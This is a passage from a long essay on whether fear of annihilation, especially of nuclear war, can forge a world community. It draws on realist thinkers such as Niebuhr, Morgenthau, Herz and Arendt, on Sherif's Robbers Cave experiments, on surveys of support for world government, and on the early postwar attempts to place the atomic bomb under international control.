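# Whether a shared threat to human survival can create a world community

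## What the realists hoped fear of annihilation would do

Political writers of the mid-twentieth century used "world community" to mean people across the world who share enough loyalty and trust to accept common decisions, including those that go against their own nation. Few people would say one exists. The question of whether a shared threat to human survival could create one became pressing in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. It has come up again over the ozone layer, the climate, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

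The most careful early answers came from the realists, a loose group of writers who saw international politics as a struggle for power among states without a common ruler. Reinhold Niebuhr was an American Protestant theologian who often wrote about foreign policy. Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer by training, wrote *Politics Among Nations* (1948), for decades a standard American textbook. John Herz, another émigré from Germany, coined the phrase "security dilemma" to describe how one state's efforts to be safe frighten its neighbours into arming. None of them had much patience with schemes for reforming the world on paper, but after the atomic bomb, all of them had to take seriously the idea of a world government, a single authority with the power to make and enforce law over all states. They thought such a government would fail without a world community beneath it, and they could not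 find one. This led to the hope that fear of annihilation might create it.

### Why a government needed a community

The dispute over world government predates the atomic bomb. Niebuhr (1942) sorted plans for the post-war order into idealist ones, which called for a single global government, and realist ones, whose backers doubted that anyone could set one up. Hiroshima seemed to settle the matter for the idealists. Emery Reves, a publicist for world federation, argued that war breaks out wherever social units of equal sovereignty meet, and stops once they hand their sovereignty to a larger unit. On that view, the bomb only made world government more urgent.

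The realists partly agreed. Two months after Hiroshima, Niebuhr (1945) argued in *The Atomic Issue* that people must abolish either war or the bomb. He doubted that a ban on the bomb alone would work, because inspectors would have to search every physics laboratory, every mine and almost every type of factory, and the searches would themselves feed suspicion. Even a successful ban would only keep the bomb out of the start of a major war, since the countries fighting could build it before the war ended. That left abolishing war, which would require some authority above the states.

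Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* uses a later definition of a world state, taken from the political scientist Alexander Wendt. Such a state must hold a monopoly of force that its subjects regard as legitimate, and it must be able to make and enforce law over all of them and act as a single body. Technical and military means could conceivably supply most of these requirements, but legitimacy has to come from the people who obey, which is why community matters.

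In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau asked why groups inside a nation seldom go to war with each other. He answered that the state's overwhelming force would stop them from getting away with it, and that they do not want to. They are more loyal to the nation than to a party, class or region, and they expect at least rough justice, so a group that loses this year still thinks it worth pressing its claim by lawful means next year. Morgenthau found neither this loyalty nor this expectation of justice above the level of the nation.

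In 1939 the British historian E. H. Carr offered a sharper test, which Hoskins discusses in a University of Chicago dissertation on Niebuhr and his British contemporaries. Carr granted that a world community existed in a limited sense, because people talked and to some extent behaved as if it did. It fell short because its members did not treat each other as equals or accept that the good of the whole comes before the good of the part. Nations in such a limited community cooperate when it suits them. A government needs a community that meets both of Carr's conditions, because it has to settle cases where somebody loses.

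James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who had become a fierce anticommunist, came close to arguing that force, rather than shared fear, could create a world community. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) wanted an American-led order resting on control of atomic weapons. Morgenthau objected to such ideas on practical grounds, since a conqueror of the world would need millions of soldiers and police to hold down an unwilling mankind and would have to keep them loyal. Niebuhr reached a similar view for different reasons. In *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, the theologian Robin Lovin reads him as arguing that power creates some legitimacy of its own, but that authority ultimately depends on a reputation for justice, and that American power alone could not hold together even an alliance of friendly nations.

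Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, thought the realists had overdone this. He pointed to the American Civil War, in which a government used coercion to unify a country whose "organic" bonds had failed. He also noted that Morgenthau had borrowed a test for new governments from John Stuart Mill, who asked whether a people would accept the government, do what was needed to keep it standing, and do what it required of them. Speer objected that Mill wanted simple answers to those questions and did not demand a fully formed society first. The objection has some merit, but the Union of 1861 had seventy years of common government behind it and the loyalty of most of its population, so the war is better evidence that force can rescue a community than that it can start one.

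Niebuhr held that communities grow out of a long history of cohesion which no contract can replace, and he thought mankind might hover "for some centuries" between success and failure in building a tolerable world order. But he also estimated that any capable nation could reproduce the American bomb within eighteen months to three years, and the Soviet Union did so in four years. Mankind needed something to make community grow perhaps a hundred times faster, and fear was almost the only candidate anyone proposed.

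### Fear as a solvent

Some of the scientists who had built the bomb were the first to hope that fear of it could lead to a better order. According to Niebuhr, they worried that Washington would spoil the chance to use "the world wide fear of the bomb" in this way if it used its new prestige to bargain for small advantages. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, called this hope the "atomic solvent". He accepted that the atomic arms race came from distrust and produced more of it, but he thought the common fear of atomic war could grow large enough to dissolve both the old suspicions and the new ones if America took the moral lead.

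The realists hoped fear would change how ordinary citizens and ministers compared the risks of keeping and giving up national sovereignty. Before 1945, giving it up looked dangerous and keeping it looked fairly safe. After 1945, keeping it carried a risk of total destruction. If that risk is vivid enough, keeping sovereignty frightens people more than giving it up, and even those who still dislike each other have a reason to accept a common ruler.

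In a 1943 book, before he knew of the atomic bomb, Niebuhr wrote of a "lash of fear" that would help drive nations out of anarchy. Hoskins explains that Niebuhr thought fear was necessary because strong states, whose support is indispensable, find any loss of sovereignty so unsettling that hope alone will not move them. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), Niebuhr called the world community "mankind's final possibility and impossibility", meaning that history kept pushing people towards it but they would never wholly achieve it. Jeremy Sabella's *The Peril and Promise of World Community* attributes this push to a moral sense that obligations cross borders and to technology that had made nations depend on each other before they could manage that dependence. Fear of the bomb could plausibly work alongside both.

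Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later expressed a more modest version of the hope. Worldview's *Two Americas* quotes him on the "grim and ironic community of interest" that now joined enemies as well as friends. He added that this had nothing to do with loving one's enemies. People who detest each other can still strike a bargain over a common interest, but Cousins's hope required much more than that.

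### Common danger and common enemy

In October 1945, Niebuhr doubted that the fear would be strong enough. "Ultimate perils, however great, have a less lively influence upon the human imagination" than the resentments and frictions of the moment, he wrote, citing the worsening quarrel with Moscow as evidence. He thought the best available policy might be to share the secret of the bomb with the Russians, but conceded that no American government would dare to propose it. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the bomb for much of his life, described a similar failure in 1956 as blindness to the apocalypse. He argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture and therefore cannot properly fear.

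Richard Fagley, a Protestant writer on international affairs, had a more damaging objection, because it would hold even if everyone were terrified. Replying to Cousins and Reves in *World Government vs. World Community*, Fagley (1946) denied that people feared atomic war in general. Americans feared a Soviet Union that might one day have the bomb, and Russians feared an America that already had it. A common danger threatens everyone but comes from no particular enemy, while a common enemy is an identifiable opponent that threatens all the members of a group at once. Cousins was relying on a common danger to unite people, but Fagley thought that only a common enemy had ever done so.

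Fagley used the example that federalists liked best. Between 1787 and 1790 the thirteen American states gave up much of their sovereignty to a new national government, partly because they feared war. In the early *Federalist* papers, Fagley found that John Jay and Alexander Hamilton wrote about Britain, France and Spain, threats to commerce and borders, and the likelihood that separate states would make their own foreign alliances and drag each other into Europe's wars. He concluded that the fear that helped persuade states such as Virginia and New York to unite was a fear of particular dangers, one that "had a local habitation and a name".

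The Roman historian Sallust made this observation long before Fagley. The National Interest's *Does America Need an Enemy?* (2016) cites his view that the destruction of Carthage, Rome's great rival, led to the republic's civil strife, because Romans turned on each other once they no longer feared an enemy. If Sallust was right, a named enemy can hold a people together, but perhaps only for as long as they fear it. This counts against optimists of every kind, since it suggests that even a fear that unites people has little lasting effect.

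In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Niebuhr took up the same theme and granted that the fear of mutual destruction was one of the few strands tying the world together. But he knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared each other, though he knew of many whom fear of a common foe had united. He concluded, in a phrase that Hoskins quotes, that a structure of government is sound only "if its height is proportionate to the strength of the materials", and fear of each other was a poor material.

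Fagley's one worked example, the American founding, in some ways supports the hope that fear will unite the world less than he suggested. Jay also told his readers that Americans shared a language, a religion and a common descent, and they had just fought a war side by side, so the foreign threat was acting on people who were already partly united. Anyone who uses the founding as a model for the world has to explain how a world community could form without a foreign enemy or prior kinship. On the other hand, the claim that no common danger has ever united mankind is weaker evidence against the hope than it sounds, because before 1945 mankind had never faced a man-made danger to all of its members.

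According to Craig, the political scientist Daniel Deudney wants a federal union of the world, with divided powers and mutual restraints, instead of a centralised world state. Deudney sees an advantage in humanity's lack of outside enemies, extraterrestrials aside, because a world government would need no army facing outward and could therefore be much less dangerous to liberty than ordinary states are. By Fagley's reasoning, however, a world without outside enemies also lacks what makes unions form.

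Fagley also thought that fear was already turning the campaign for world government into one more quarrel between the two sides. A minority at a federalist conference in Dublin, New Hampshire, wanted a "nuclear union" of the countries where individual liberty existed, which would have left out the Soviet Union. Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union at the new United Nations, called talk of revising its charter dangerous. Lovin quotes Niebuhr as saying that same spring that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian". Niebuhr had already noted that it would be easier to set an authority over ten roughly equal powers than over two, since no constitution could gather enough strength to hold two powers that large. Two rivals are also especially likely to treat a common danger as an enemy, because each can easily see the other as its source. American proposals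 for international control of atomic energy, which ended in the Baruch Plan of 1946, met this suspicion.

Fagley thought common threats could be useful. He quoted a Protestant commission's statement that economic and social problems threatened everyone and could be fought together, and that "by striving together, they will develop a sense of fellowship". In this account, fear has a smaller role than Cousins gave it. Fear gets people to start working together, and any loyalty that results comes from the work. Psychologists later tested a similar idea in experiments on rival groups.

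### Minds that might change

The hydrogen bomb, which both superpowers had tested by the mid-1950s, revived the hope that a shared threat could create a world community. People who held this hope now tended to say that everyone would have to think differently, and that the scale of the danger might lead them to do so.

Niebuhr only partly changed his position. Hamish Stirling (2020), in *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Nuclear Dilemma*, describes his horror on learning that the "tactical" weapons he had been willing to consider were as powerful as the bombs used on Japan. He now saw no security in either the armaments that realists recommended or the disarmament schemes of the idealists. Craig, in an earlier book, took this as the collapse of Niebuhr's realism, since a theory that accepts endless conflict between states is hard to defend once conflict could destroy humanity. Stirling disagrees,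 pointing out that Niebuhr had always thought the national interest open to argument and had defined good politics as finding where self-interest and the general welfare overlap. Shared danger enlarges that overlap, so on Stirling's reading Niebuhr could treat nuclear war as a common problem without supposing that either camp would stop being selfish. Stirling's reading is more persuasive, but it explains only why the two camps might cooperate and gives Russians no reason to accept being outvoted by Americans.

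According to Speer, Morgenthau held that permanent peace requires a world state, that a world state requires a world community, and that no sense of world community can develop until statesmen ease the tensions between nations by returning to wise diplomacy. In works of 1960 and 1961, Morgenthau argued that nuclear weapons had made the nation-state obsolete as a protector of its people, and Craig counts him among those who held that only a world state could solve the nuclear problem for good. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay on Morgenthau's legacy, this position has long baffled readers who know him as the founder of modern realism, and Speer attributed it to "theoretical confusion". The argument is consistent enough, but it doesn't explain why diplomats, whose rivalry the theory explains so well, would begin to ease the tensions. Fear is the obvious candidate, but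 Morgenthau relied on it only to bring statesmen to the negotiating table.

Herz gave the fullest account of how fear might change loyalties. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that the territorial state had won people's allegiance because its frontiers and fortresses protected them like a hard shell. Bombers, and then missiles with nuclear warheads, could pass over that shell. Once no state could protect its people by its own strength, Herz reasoned, the survival of each depended on the survival of all, and it became realistic for the first time to see mankind as one group. He did not expect this outlook, which he called universalism, to take hold soon. The superpowers would first have to gain time by accepting each other's spheres of influence and avoiding provocation. Meanwhile, attitudes might shift among ordinary people as well as leaders.

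Herz's argument is attractively simple because it explains a new loyalty by the same cause as the old one. People had given their allegiance to whatever kept them safe, and he predicted they would do so again. But in "The Territorial State Revisited" (1968), he admitted that the nation-state was proving much more durable than he had forecast. People still felt protected by states that, on his analysis, could no longer protect them.

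The German philosopher Karl Jaspers was more hopeful. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949) he distinguished a world empire, in which one power rules by force, from a world order, in which peoples agree to limit their own sovereignty. He wanted unity to come from communication, through which people from different traditions would come to understand each other without giving those traditions up. In his 1958 book on the atom bomb he argued that treaties and institutions would fail unless individuals changed their way of thinking, and that the threat might finally move them to do so. But Jaspers also saw a second danger, total rule of the kind he had lived under in Nazi Germany and saw in the Soviet Union, and he would not say that avoiding the bomb always came first. Even the most hopeful of these writers therefore included a particular opponent in the common danger he described.

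In her 1957 essay "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?", the political theorist Hannah Arendt, Jaspers's former student, agreed that technology had given all peoples a common present. But it had given them no common past and no guarantee of a common future. She thought the strongest symbol of mankind's unity was the possibility that one country's weapons, used on the judgment of a few men, might end all human life. She called the resulting bond negative solidarity, a unity that rests only on the fear of global destruction. People joined in this way want an agreement not to use the weapons, and beyond that they may just want a slightly less unified world. She thought that making people answerable for everything on earth could as easily produce apathy, nationalist withdrawal or blind revolt as love of mankind.

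Arendt also doubted that a world government was worth having. She thought that being a citizen meant being one citizen among others, in one country among others. A single sovereign holding all the means of violence would end political life as she understood it, so she preferred a federation of peoples. Her objection holds even if fear leads people to accept a world ruler. They might still not be a community, because people who obey only to stay alive have agreed on nothing else.

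### The argument each way

Nobody in this debate laid out the hope as a single argument, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Since nuclear weapons, no state can protect its people by its own strength.
2. Every people therefore shares with every other, enemies included, an interest in preventing nuclear war.
3. People who grasp this will come to fear the war more than they fear each other.
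4. People who fear the war most will accept a common authority that can prevent it, even when its decisions go against their nation.
5. Living under that authority, and finding it tolerably fair, will turn their acceptance into loyalty.
6. So fear of annihilation can produce a world community.

The case against it runs:

1. A government over all states cannot last on force alone; it needs loyalty.
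2. Loyalty grows slowly, out of shared history and the experience of just treatment.
3. Fear speeds this up only when it has a definite object outside the group.
4. Mankind has no such object, and what each nation actually fears is the bomb in its rival's hands.
5. Fear of the bomb therefore strengthens loyalty to the nation and distrust of everyone else.
6. So fear of annihilation will not produce a world community, and may delay one.

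Niebuhr, Fagley and Arendt would all have agreed with Cousins that nuclear war was a shared danger and that everybody had an interest in avoiding it. The two sides disagreed mainly about what frightened people fear, which is a factual question that can be investigated. Cousins could be right only if Americans and Russians in a crisis dread the war itself rather than each other. The two sides also disagreed about whether the habit of obeying a common authority makes people loyal to it, though Niebuhr half agreed that it does. Hoskins reads him as wanting institutions and community to grow together, with community always a little ahead.

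Kenneth Waltz, a later American realist, held that nuclear weapons make war between their owners so plainly suicidal that fear keeps the peace without any change in the international system. If Waltz is right, nobody needs a world community for survival, and the better fear deters war, the less pressure there is to build one. Craig answers that states able to fight a nuclear war will sooner or later fight one. Neither claim is easy to test, because a long peace is consistent with both.

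### Four steps from fear to loyalty

Much confusion about shared threats comes from taking evidence of cooperation as evidence of community. Four steps separate a shared fear from a community in the realists' sense:

1. Shared recognition: rivals see the same threat, and see it as a threat to all of them.
2. Joint action: they do something about it together that costs each of them something.
3. Shared authority: they accept a body whose decisions bind them when they object.
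4. Shared loyalty: they stand by that body, and by each other, when their own nation would gain by leaving.

What leaders and publics say the danger is, in private as well as in speeches, is good evidence of whether they recognise a shared threat. Alarm that rises and falls with the rival's arsenal or behaviour supports Fagley's view, while alarm about the weapons themselves, whoever holds them, supports Cousins's.

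Joint action supports the realists' hope when states give up something they would have kept without the threat. An agreement that suits each party for separate reasons shows little about the effect of fear, and an arms race that follows a shared alarm counts heavily against that hope. Because motives are usually mixed, the best evidence comes from cases where the threat became clearer at a known moment and policy changed soon afterwards.

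States share authority, at least on one subject, when they submit to inspections they cannot refuse or majority votes they can lose. Even an ambitious treaty does not achieve this if its members can still block decisions or walk out. Fagley expected each great power to keep its veto in the Security Council until trust had grown.

Shared loyalty is the hardest to observe, and opinion polls are a poor guide to it. In surveys Speer cites, support in Western countries for a world government strong enough to keep the peace ranged from a large minority to a substantial majority, depending on how the question was phrased. But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Better evidence would be people accepting a real loss for the sake of foreigners because a common body has decided it, and continuing to accept it after the danger has faded. If cooperation ends once people feel safe,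 as Sallust thought Rome's did after Carthage, then they shared little more than fear.

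## Experiments on whether a common threat joins rival groups

Fagley and Niebuhr based their doubts on history, which offers few cases, none of which can be rerun. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, had already proposed a similar idea as a general rule. He argued in an essay on conflict (1908) that a fight with outsiders pulls a group together and makes it less tolerant of members who stray. But Simmel was writing about opponents, and his rule left open whether a danger without an opponent would have the same effect. Between 1949 and 1954, Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born psychologist working in the United States, tested both kinds of threat on groups of schoolboys.

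### Three summer camps

Sherif's three studies followed the same plan. He and his colleagues, including his wife Carolyn Sherif, chose boys of about eleven or twelve from stable Protestant families. The boys were healthy, doing well at school and strangers to one another, so old grudges or troubled homes could not explain what followed. They believed they were at an ordinary summer camp, but the senior counsellors were researchers taking notes. The boys would first form two groups by hiking, cooking and camping separately. A tournament with prizes would then set the groups against each other, and finally the staff would try to reconcile them.

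The first camp, in Connecticut in 1949, took 24 boys. They mixed freely for three days, and then the researchers split them into two groups so as to separate friends. Sherif and Sherif report in *Ingroup and Intergroup Relations* that only 35 per cent of the boys' choices of friends were in their new groups. During the tournament, the Red Devils and the Bull Dogs raided each other's cabins and hoarded green apples as ammunition, and boys turned against those they had named as best friends on arrival. When one boy of high standing went to the other group on a "peace mission", they threw apples at him, and his own group reprimanded him when he returned.

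The staff then brought in a team from outside the camp as a common enemy, to play against a team representing the whole camp. Hostility between the camp's two groups fell. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif called the results effective but gave no figures. In *Integrating Field Work and Laboratory in Small Group Research*, he mentioned that after the experiment the boys resisted efforts to break up the groups and get them mixing. He dropped the method from his last camp because uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run".

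Sherif ended the second camp, held in New York State in 1953, before the reconciliation stage and blamed, among other things, "errors of judgment in the directing of the experiment". The psychologist Gina Perry later went through the records and interviewed some of the men who had attended as boys. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the boys made friends in the first days and resented the staff for separating them. When the winners of one game congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a senior counsellor called them "soft". The staff adjusted scores to keep the rivalry close, and some of them pulled down a tent in the hope that one group would blame the other. Both groups accused the staff of favouritism instead. A rumour spread that the staff wanted the boys to fight, and then a boy found a notebook that confirmed it.

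The British psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that each of these camps contained three groups, the third being the researchers. On that view, the 1953 camp was partly an unplanned common-enemy experiment. Perry describes shared resentment but no organised alliance, so the case is only suggestive. Still, the boys shared a grievance and had specific people to blame for it, which Fagley thought a union required.

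Sherif had money for one more attempt. O. J. Harvey, the graduate student who organised it, looked for athletic boys who would compete hard. In 1954, twenty-two of them came to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in two groups, on separate buses, and at first neither group knew the other was there. Once the tournament started, the rivalry turned nasty. The Eagles burned a Rattlers banner after losing a baseball game. The Rattlers seized the Eagles' flag the next morning, and scuffles and raids became common.

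The staff first tried bringing the groups together at meals, a film and a fireworks display, but the boys threw food and insulted each other. The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, Sherif's term for goals that rival groups all want and none can reach alone. They cut the camp's water to a trickle and told the boys it would run out by nightfall. Search parties from each group followed the pipe to a tank about a mile away and found the fault together. When the boys asked for another film, the staff said the camp could not afford the rental, so the groups pooled their money and voted on which film to get. Later, a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, and hungry boys from both groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope.

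Sherif measured the boys' attitudes at the height of the conflict and again after these tasks. The share of friendship choices that went to the other group rose from almost none to 23 per cent in one group and 36 per cent in the other. He also asked the boys how many of their rivals deserved labels such as "sneaky". The share of ratings that applied such a label to all of them fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 per cent in the other. The boys asked to go home on the same bus, and one group spent a five-dollar prize on refreshments for everybody.

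The water shortage is the nearest thing in these studies to a common danger, because it threatened everyone and no rival had caused it. On its own, it did very little to improve the boys' feelings toward the other group. They celebrated finding the fault but went back to their old recriminations when they reached camp. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that friction faded only over a series of tasks, as habits that had worked in one activity spread to others. For example, the groups took turns in the meal line and later took turns performing at a joint campfire. This is close to the fellowship through "striving together" that Fagley had expected. Even then, most of the boys' friends were in their own group, so the two groups were on good terms but had not become one.

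Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* quotes the psychologist Roger Brown calling it "the most successful field experiment ever conducted on intergroup conflict", which seems generous. Sherif had no comparison group that skipped the joint tasks, so the end of the tournament and the passing of time may partly explain why the hostility faded, although the failure of the shared meals and films counts against this. The staff also interfered. Harvey told Perry that they let the Eagles win the tournament because some of the boys were homesick and might have left if they had lost. Perry adds that the boys were relieved when the conflict ended. Some of them may have been fighting largely because the camp seemed to expect it, which would have made their hostility easy to give up.

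### The solidarity that has to come first

The 1953 and 1954 camps had similar tournaments but very different results. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, attribute the difference to the opening days. In 1953 the boys first met as a single camp and acquired a sense of "us", so they treated the later contests as friendly. The 1954 boys had no such start. A replication by Tyerman and Spencer (1983), with boys who already knew each other well, also produced friendly competition. The 1949 camp fits this explanation badly, since those boys also started out together and still ended up throwing apples. Early friendship seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that competition will stay friendly.

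Researchers have replicated the reconciliation less often than the rivalry. Lutfy Diab, a psychologist in Beirut, repeated the design in 1963 with Christian and Muslim boys, but had to stop during the conflict stage because the fighting had become dangerous.

The sociologist Lewis Coser had already qualified Simmel's rule in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He argued that an outside threat strengthens a group only if its members already think of themselves as a group worth preserving and see the danger as a threat to them all. Otherwise the threat produces apathy or breaks the group up. His example was the Second World War, when the German attack narrowed political and social divisions in Britain but widened them in France, until the French disagreed about whether to remain an independent nation.

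This condition seriously weakens Cousins's hope when applied to humanity as a whole. If Coser was right, fear mostly strengthens solidarity that already exists, and we should expect a global danger to produce apathy and division where there is little solidarity. Arendt feared much the same result. Cousins could still be right, because solidarity comes in degrees and Coser did not say how much is enough. So it is important to know how much loyalty to humanity people already have, and whether a shared danger adds any.

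### Measuring loyalty to humanity

McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) published the Identification With All Humanity scale, a questionnaire, in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*. Respondents answer each item three times, about people in their community, people in their country and "all humans everywhere". The items cover such things as how close they feel to each group and how much they want to help its members when they are in need. According to Films For Action (2018), the researchers wanted to measure attachment to humanity independently of attachment to community and country. Otherwise, a high score might only identify people who feel warmly towards every group.

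Psychologists disagree a little about what the scale measures. Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, found that the answers reflect two underlying traits, where the original paper had proposed one. Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2021), in *Identification with all humanity*, tested students in five countries and concluded that the scale measures one overall trait with two parts. This structure was similar enough across countries to allow some comparisons.

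People who score high on identification with all humanity do seem to act on it. *Identification with All of Humanity (IWAH) Predicts Extraordinary Altruism* (Marsh, 2023) compared 27 altruistic kidney donors with 56 similar people who had not donated. With each additional point on the humanity part of the scale, a person was 80 per cent more likely to be one of the donors. The sample is small, and the donors filled in the questionnaire after giving up a kidney, which may have affected how they saw themselves. *Prosociality and health* (Barragan and Meltzoff) links the scale to people's willingness to take precautions against COVID-19. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* cites an older kind of evidence, studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. The quality these rescuers most often shared was a sense "of belonging to one human family".

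So some people are loyal enough to humanity to make heavy sacrifices for it. They appear to be rare, and the rescuers, at least, seem to have had this loyalty before the emergency.

Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues came closer to testing whether danger can add to such loyalty in *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (2012). Pyszczynski helped to found terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their own group and harden towards others. The experiments involved Americans, and Palestinian citizens of Israel during the Gaza war of early 2009. After a reminder of death, people who thought about climate change as a disaster for the whole world favoured peace more than people who thought about a local disaster. Cousins would have predicted this. But people answered within minutes of the prompt, and one of the theory's basic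 findings has since failed to replicate. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues at 21 laboratories could not reproduce the finding that reminders of death make people favour those who defend their country. The climate result deserves little weight until someone repeats it on a large sample.

Questionnaires also don't require respondents to give anything up, so games in which players must do so to be generous are a harder test. In *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous across 42 Nations* (2021), Angelo Romano and colleagues had more than 18,000 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by keeping what they have, but both do better if both give than if both keep. Some played with a compatriot, some with a foreigner and some with a partner of unknown nationality. People favoured their compatriots to a similar degree across the countries, whether their choices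 were private or public.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan and colleagues, 2011) gives some reason to think that people with this preference can also be loyal to a wider group. It reports a game, run in six countries including Iran, Russia and the United States, in which players could contribute to a pool shared with people around the world. Those who identified more strongly with the world as a whole contributed more, even after the researchers allowed for what players expected others to give. Neither game contained a threat. In other games, everyone loses their money unless the group contributes enough in total, but those games are mainly relevant to climate negotiations.

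### Asking people about a world government

People might accept a common authority because they think it would be useful, even if they feel little for humanity. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries about a world government between 2017 and 2021. The countries included China, India, Russia, the United States, Kenya, Egypt, Hungary and Britain. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen version of the proposal on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

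One version did not describe the world government. In another, it was democratic, with people worldwide represented through elections "or other ways of citizen participation". In a third, it had "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, and national governments handled all other matters. Some respondents saw the democratic and global-issues descriptions combined. In the 2021 round, two further versions used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

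Ghassim and Pauli report the share in favour of each version in two ways, counting every country equally and weighting countries by population:

| World government described as | Countries equal | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues, with COVID-19 as the example | 64% | 69% |
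| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues, with COVID-19 as the example | 72% | 74% |

Without a description, the proposal failed to win a majority in 11 of the 17 countries. Adding a description won over most of those countries, but the United States rejected every version. Seventy per cent of Americans opposed the proposal without a description, and 55 per cent opposed a democratic government limited to global issues. That version had the support of 56 per cent in Russia, 58 per cent in Argentina and at least 75 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya and four other countries. Support tended to be lower in countries that were richer, freer or more powerful.

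These results are little evidence that an immediate danger makes people more supportive of a common authority. Mentioning the pandemic while it was still going on raised support about as much as mentioning a list of slower problems, although only respondents in the ten countries of the 2021 round saw the pandemic versions. Promising elections raised support just as much as either. Respondents may have cared as much about who would control such a government as about what it would protect them from.

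Much of this support was also lukewarm. Of the 69 per cent who backed a democratic government limited to global issues, 28 points were "somewhat" in favour and only 17 strongly. The question did not mention taxes, lost votes or soldiers, so respondents did not have to weigh them. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* also found that most people do not regard present global governance as highly undemocratic, so it is doubtful that many feel an urgent need to replace it.

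Approval of a policy is somewhat better evidence of loyalty when respondents know that the policy would cost their country money. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes surveys by Fabre and colleagues about a global climate scheme of this kind, conducted in the United States and four Western European countries. Suspecting that people might exaggerate their support to look generous, they used a list experiment, in which respondents reveal only how many items on a list they support, not which ones. They found no exaggeration, and six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included the scheme. Yet respondents paid nothing themselves, and nobody had imposed the policy on them, so the survey falls short of Carr's test of a community.

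### How far boys and respondents can stand for states

According to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, Sherif and his colleagues saw the campers as mirrors of global unrest. Sherif also compared the way conflict reshaped the groups to the Cold War's effects on American life. Perry (2018), in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, complains that public accounts of the experiment turn the boys into "stand-ins for countries". She is concerned for the boys, but the comparison is also questionable for states.

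The comparison between the boys' groups and nations partly holds. The boy who tried to make peace was like a minister who is more willing to reconcile than his public is, and Sherif thought that leaders cannot negotiate away a hostility their followers still feel. Superordinate goals helped because they let leaders make friendly moves without looking like traitors. Diplomats would need something similar to ease tensions before any community existed, as Morgenthau hoped they might.

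The camp differed from the world in more important ways, though, and nearly all of them made reconciliation easier. The groups were a week or two old, and their members had the same religion, schooling and sort of home. Each crisis ended within hours, and the boys could see that their efforts had worked. Pulling on the rope did not weaken anyone, whereas a state that gives up weapons is exposed if its rival cheats. Above all, the staff acted as a government. They controlled the water, the food and the truck, told both groups what the danger was, and decided when the tournament was over. The boys learned to cooperate under an authority that neither group had to create or could overthrow, which is what the realists were looking for and could not find. The 1953 camp, where the boys stopped trusting the staff, never got as far as reconciliation.

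Survey respondents are poor stand-ins for governments, for a different reason. They can report what a public would tolerate, but governments do the negotiating and may have more to lose from a world authority than their citizens do. Public approval also influences some governments more than others. If Kenyans and Egyptians favoured a world government but Americans refused it, it would lack the country with the strongest armed forces. Ghassim and Pauli name American opinion as a potential obstacle to any such plan.

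## The attempt to put the atomic bomb under international control, 1945 to 1949

In the months after Hiroshima, governments first tested the hope that fear would unite mankind. The fear was fresh, only one state had the bomb, and the two strongest powers had just won a war on the same side. Hitler had given the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union a common enemy, and for four years they had shared supplies and planned campaigns despite considerable distrust. But the Americans and British had built the bomb without telling Moscow, which learned about it from spies.

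The Allies began to quarrel before the war was won, and by the spring of 1946 their rivalry over Greece, Iran and Manchuria was plain. Burnham was melodramatic in dating the start of a third world war to April 1944, when Greek sailors under British command mutinied at Alexandria, led, he believed, by an organisation that took its direction from Moscow. William Lydgate, the editor of the Gallup Poll, wrote that within a year of Japan's surrender almost nobody in its surveys thought Russia would cooperate with America, as Old Magazine Articles recounts. Even the closest wartime partnership, between Britain and America, broke down over the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep working together on atomic energy after the war, but in April 1946 Truman told the British that the agreement covered only basic science, and in July Congress made anything more illegal.

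The alliance is good evidence for Fagley's view that a named enemy unites people, since it joined states that had little else in common and lasted about as long as the enemy did. It also makes the years after 1945 an awkward test of whether fear of the bomb could unite people, because that fear began in the same month the last common enemy surrendered, when the two powers it would have had to unite were already drifting apart.

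### A plan to own the dangerous parts

Some American officials wanted to approach Moscow early. Before Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had thought the bomb would be a "master card" in bargaining over the post-war world. According to Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), the bombing shook him so much that he changed his mind and joined Dean Acheson of the State Department in pressing for international control.

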